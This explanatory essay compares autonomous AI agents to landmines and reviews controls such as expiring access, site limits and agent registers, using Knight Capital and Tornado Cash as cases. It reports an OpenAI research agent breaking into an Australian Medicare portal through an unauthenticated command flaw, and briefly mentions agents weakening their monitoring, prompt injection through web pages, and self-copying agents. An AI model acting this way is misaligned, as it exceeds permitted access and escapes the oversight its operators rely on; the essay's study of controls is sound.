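In the refund case, the last human decision comes moments before the request, but in the flat search it may have come weeks earlier. A dot with permission to send emails could keep writing to landlords after its owner has signed a lease and forgotten about it. That does far less harm than a mine, but both happen because the owner's circumstances changed and nobody told the machine.

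### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into the Medicare portal, where it had found that the public reporting interface would pass commands to the server without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the server's program files and left a small test file.

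OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or set up a way to return. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects were minor and called the incident "completely unacceptable".

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of billions of agent runs | 54 |
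| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |

The farmer's mine lay in the ground for years before it did harm, whereas here the long delay came after the harm. But for almost three months the agency, like the farmer, did not know about a danger on its own ground. Anybody else who found the flaw could have used it. OpenAI knew by 12 August and took another 29 days to write to the agency. The judges in the Corfu Channel case held Albania liable for a similar failure to warn.

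ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government plans a regulator for AI safety. It could penalise companies that do not report such incidents "rapidly". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a government review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. This would apply to a company if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

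For an offence of this kind, prosecutors would only have to show that the company left out a reasonable step. They would not have to prove that somebody intended or foresaw the harm, as they may have to with mines. But somebody has to decide which steps are reasonable, and the limits on mines suggest some candidates.

### Mine limits in software

| Limit on mines | Counterpart for an agent | Main weakness |
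|---|---|---|
| Time: self-destruction | Access that expires unless somebody renews it | Useless against an agent that gets in without credentials |
| Place: fences and guards | Permission to use only certain sites, files and accounts | Holds only if something outside the agent enforces it |
| Target: a selective fuze | A list of allowed actions | One allowed action can serve many purposes |
| Trigger: command detonation | A person approves each action | People approve without looking |
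| Minefield map | A register of running agents | Somebody has to read it |
| Clearance | Switching off the agent and removing its code and access | No one is responsible for old systems |

An expiry date is more dependable on an access key than on a mine, because the server can check it at every request and there is no timer for a hard landing to damage. Since 2 December, a dot can sign in to websites with its owner's saved passwords. The owner approves the sign-in, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the browser's cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The website's operator sets the length of the session without knowing how long the owner needs the dot. On many sites, each visit also restarts the session timer, so a dot that visits every day might never need the owner's approval again.

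Renewed consent fits the owner's purpose better but takes more attention. Suppose a firm runs 200 agents like the one that reorders spare parts, and each loses its permissions unless its manager renews them every 90 days. If a manager leaves, her agent keeps running for 45 days on average. Renewal every 30 days cuts this to 15 but raises the number of renewals the firm's managers make each year from about 800 to about 2,400. They may start clicking "renew" without thinking, as the clerk did with his two hundred daily orders. A firm could limit frequent renewal to agents that can spend money or delete things.

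An expiry date would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because the agent did not need a password, but a limit on place might have. Dot owners can choose which websites their dots may open, and a company can configure its network so that an agent cannot reach any others. A written instruction to stay on certain sites is weaker, since it depends on the agent following it. OpenAI's research agent evidently had wide access, because when one government site blocked it, it could go on to the next. The case therefore shows the risk of wide access, but not how well a narrow list of permitted sites would have worked.

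Lists of allowed actions have the same weakness as pressure plates, because both treat very different cases alike. A mine that takes 200 kilograms to set off can be triggered by a bus as well as a lorry full of soldiers, and permission to "send emails" covers a letter of resignation as well as a lunch invitation. The requests that broke into the Medicare server went through the same public interface as ordinary queries, so a rule that allowed queries to public statistics portals could have let them through.

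A second program that reads what each action contains can be more selective. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a check, along with custom rules that owners can write. A maker's description of its own safeguard is weak evidence of how often the safeguard fails, as the M85 bomblet showed. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI acknowledges a stranger can still hide instructions in a web page, which the agent may follow as if they came from its owner. OpenAI's protections reduce this risk but do not remove it. Landmines do not carry the same risk, because a passer-by can set off a mine but cannot give it a new target.

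An owner who approves a single action is like the soldier with a switch. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval. An owner who sees the item and the price can judge a purchase fairly well. Approving a sign-in is closer to pulling the pin on a mine, because the owner agrees in one click to everything the dot may later do on that site, apart from actions that need their own approval. One product can therefore contain both kinds of control, and an owner who remembers giving approval may not remember which kind it was.

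Large organisations may also lose count of their agents. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, eligible business customers on its Enterprise plan get Dots by default from 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opts out, and each member can create one. A firm with 5,000 employees could end up with 5,000 agents without ever having decided, as a firm, to adopt them. Users can pause their dots at any time, but they may forget they have them. A register should be easier to keep than a minefield map, because the provider's servers already record every dot. But OpenAI also had records of the Medicare run, and it still took weeks to find the break-in among billions of other records.

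### Knight Capital and the program nobody removed

On 1 August 2012 Power Peg, a program that the American stockbroker Knight Capital had stopped using nine years earlier, began to trade again. In about 45 minutes it left the firm with so many unwanted shares that Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC, which regulates American stock markets, traced the loss to Power Peg in its settlement with Knight, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

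Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped the program when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in the system and did not retest Power Peg. After that, the counter would no longer stop the program if anything started it.

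In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order that switches a function on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked his work. When trading began, the flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

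The flag set off Power Peg just as weight on the track sets off a mine. The signal was the same as in 2003, but the people sending it now meant something else by it. They were acting on a recent decision to run the new scheme, and nobody on duty had in mind the decision, made nine years earlier, to leave Power Peg in place.

From 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Then 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, almost 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. Technicians suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

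Knight's staff were at their desks and had the authority to disconnect the system, but still needed 45 minutes. They had no guidance on when to disconnect it and did not know which program was causing the trouble. The power to switch a machine off is much less useful to people who don't know what is running, so a firm has to make its register of running programs before an emergency.

The SEC thought that having a second person check the installation, or retesting Power Peg in 2005, could have prevented the loss. Deleting the program in 2003 would have been a surer way to prevent it. An automatic limit would have helped even if those precautions had failed. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing automatically enforced it, and Knight built up positions of about $6.65 billion. At that morning's average pace, trading would have reached $2 million in about a second. Like the limit on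 the number of engagements in the CCW's draft on autonomous weapons, an automatic stop can work even if nobody understands the fault.

The law already required much of this. Since July 2011 a US rule had required brokers to set limits in advance, keep a written description of their controls, review them regularly and have the chief executive certify them every year. Knight's description left out important trading groups. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. The firm had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when a system traded on leftover test data, but it fixed only that fault and did not look for wider problems. Yearly certification is therefore weak evidence that controls work unless someone has tested them.

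In the first case under this rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. It was clear who was responsible, and Knight, which had left the program in place, bore most of the loss, although some other investors got worse prices that morning. The army that mined the farmer's track lost nothing when she was injured. Firms whose agents mainly endanger strangers are more like the army, and have less reason of their own to clean up.

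### Tornado Cash, which nobody can switch off

Knight could at least disconnect its servers. Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a blockchain. Thousands of computers keep the same record of Ethereum's transactions, and no single owner can alter it. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service in which many people pay cryptocurrency into a common pool and later withdraw it to new addresses, so that an observer cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. Some users want privacy, and others want to hide stolen money. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change or remove its core programs, called smart contracts, which will keep working for as long as Ethereum does.

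That makes Tornado Cash the closest thing in software to a mine without a timer. One large difference is that a mine's victim sets it off unknowingly, while a thief chooses to use the mixer. The thief is plainly responsible, but the courts have had to decide what can be done about the code and whether its developers are responsible for what thieves do with it.

In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that it laundered money for North Korea and others. Six people sued, and they won on appeal in the Fifth Circuit on 26 November 2024 (*Van Loon v. TREA*, 2024). The sanctions law covers "property", and the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2024) explains that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts do not qualify because nobody can own them or keep others from using them. 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024) adds that even their creators cannot. The Treasury had therefore exceeded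 its authority, as *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* (Levin, McDonald and colleagues) also reports. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal.

The ruling interprets one word in one statute, so it does not make unchangeable code lawful in general. But it does create a bad incentive. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that if developers keep a way to upgrade their contracts, those contracts may fall under the Treasury's authority again. A developer who can still repair the code would then face more legal risk than one who has given up the ability to change it. By contrast, the law on naval mines requires a navy that loses control of its mines to be able to make them safe.

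Prosecutors have brought criminal cases against the developers instead. On 6 August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, Foley & Lardner report. The jurors could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Prosecutors want to retry Storm on both, but the judge has moved the retrial to 26 April 2027 because a motion for acquittal is still undecided, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The existing conviction carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a group that lobbies for this kind of software.

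A Dutch court went further with another developer, Alexey Pertsev, and sentenced him to 64 months for money laundering. Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison* reports that the judges found he "consciously accepted the significant chance" that the deposits came from crime. The charges covered July 2019 to August 2022, and for most of that period the developers had already given up control of the core contracts. Pertsev appealed, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction*.

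The Dutch reasoning would help a prosecutor of mine-layers more than the *Katanga* ruling would, because accepting a risk was enough to convict Pertsev. The judges did not need to show that he knew any particular thief.

The DeFi Education Fund told the court in Storm's case that upholding his conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others later misuse. That fear is reasonable for general tools, because almost any program can help a criminal. The argument is weaker when someone knows that thieves use a service heavily and still releases it without a way to stop them. In February 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed a bill to protect developers from prosecution.

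### Where the comparison with mines fails

Most agents differ from both the mine and Tornado Cash because somebody can still intervene after they start running. A dot runs on OpenAI's computers, its owner can pause it, and OpenAI can change it or shut it down. The maker of an agent keeps running it, unlike the factory that made the farmer's mine, which lost contact with the mine on the day of the sale. This narrows the responsibility gap considerably, because a company that could have inspected and stopped its agent yesterday cannot excuse itself by saying that it made its last decision years ago.

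Updates can also make an owner's knowledge of her agent out of date, a problem that mines do not have. Forlini reports that in November 2026 OpenAI began routing Dots' tasks to different underlying models, and that it released new models later that month. An owner who had learned in October what her dot did well could find by December that other software was doing the work, although she had changed nothing. The soldier's knowledge of his pressure plate stayed correct for eleven years and only the track changed, whereas an agent and its surroundings can both change. Consent should therefore lapse after a major change of model as well as after a fixed time.

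Unlike a mine, an agent can also interpret its instructions. This is partly an advantage. Like the sentry who hears that the war is over, an agent that reads the firm's emails could stop ordering spare parts once it finds that the workshop has closed. But the same ability lets an agent pursue its task by means that nobody had considered, whereas the mine did to the farmer what its designer had built it to do to a soldier. One agent that was asked to research medical spending broke into a government server. An owner therefore has to limit an agent's methods as well as its goal, and needs something other than the agent to enforce those limits, because agents have sometimes weakened the monitoring meant to restrain them.

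A minefield cannot grow, but a software agent with a computer and money to spend could start copies of itself or pass work to other agents. These might keep running after the owner switched off the original agent, so a register would have to include them. It would also help if an agent could pass on only permissions it holds itself, with expiry dates no later than its own, so that none outlasted the original permission.

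It is harder to give a warning like a minefield fence when the people affected are far away. The farmer lived near the track, so a sign beside it could have warned her. Services Australia had no connection with the experiment and no reason to expect an American company's agent at four in the morning. The agency would have learned nothing from a register kept in OpenAI's offices. If agents had to identify their operator with every request, the agency could have found out whom to call from its own logs.
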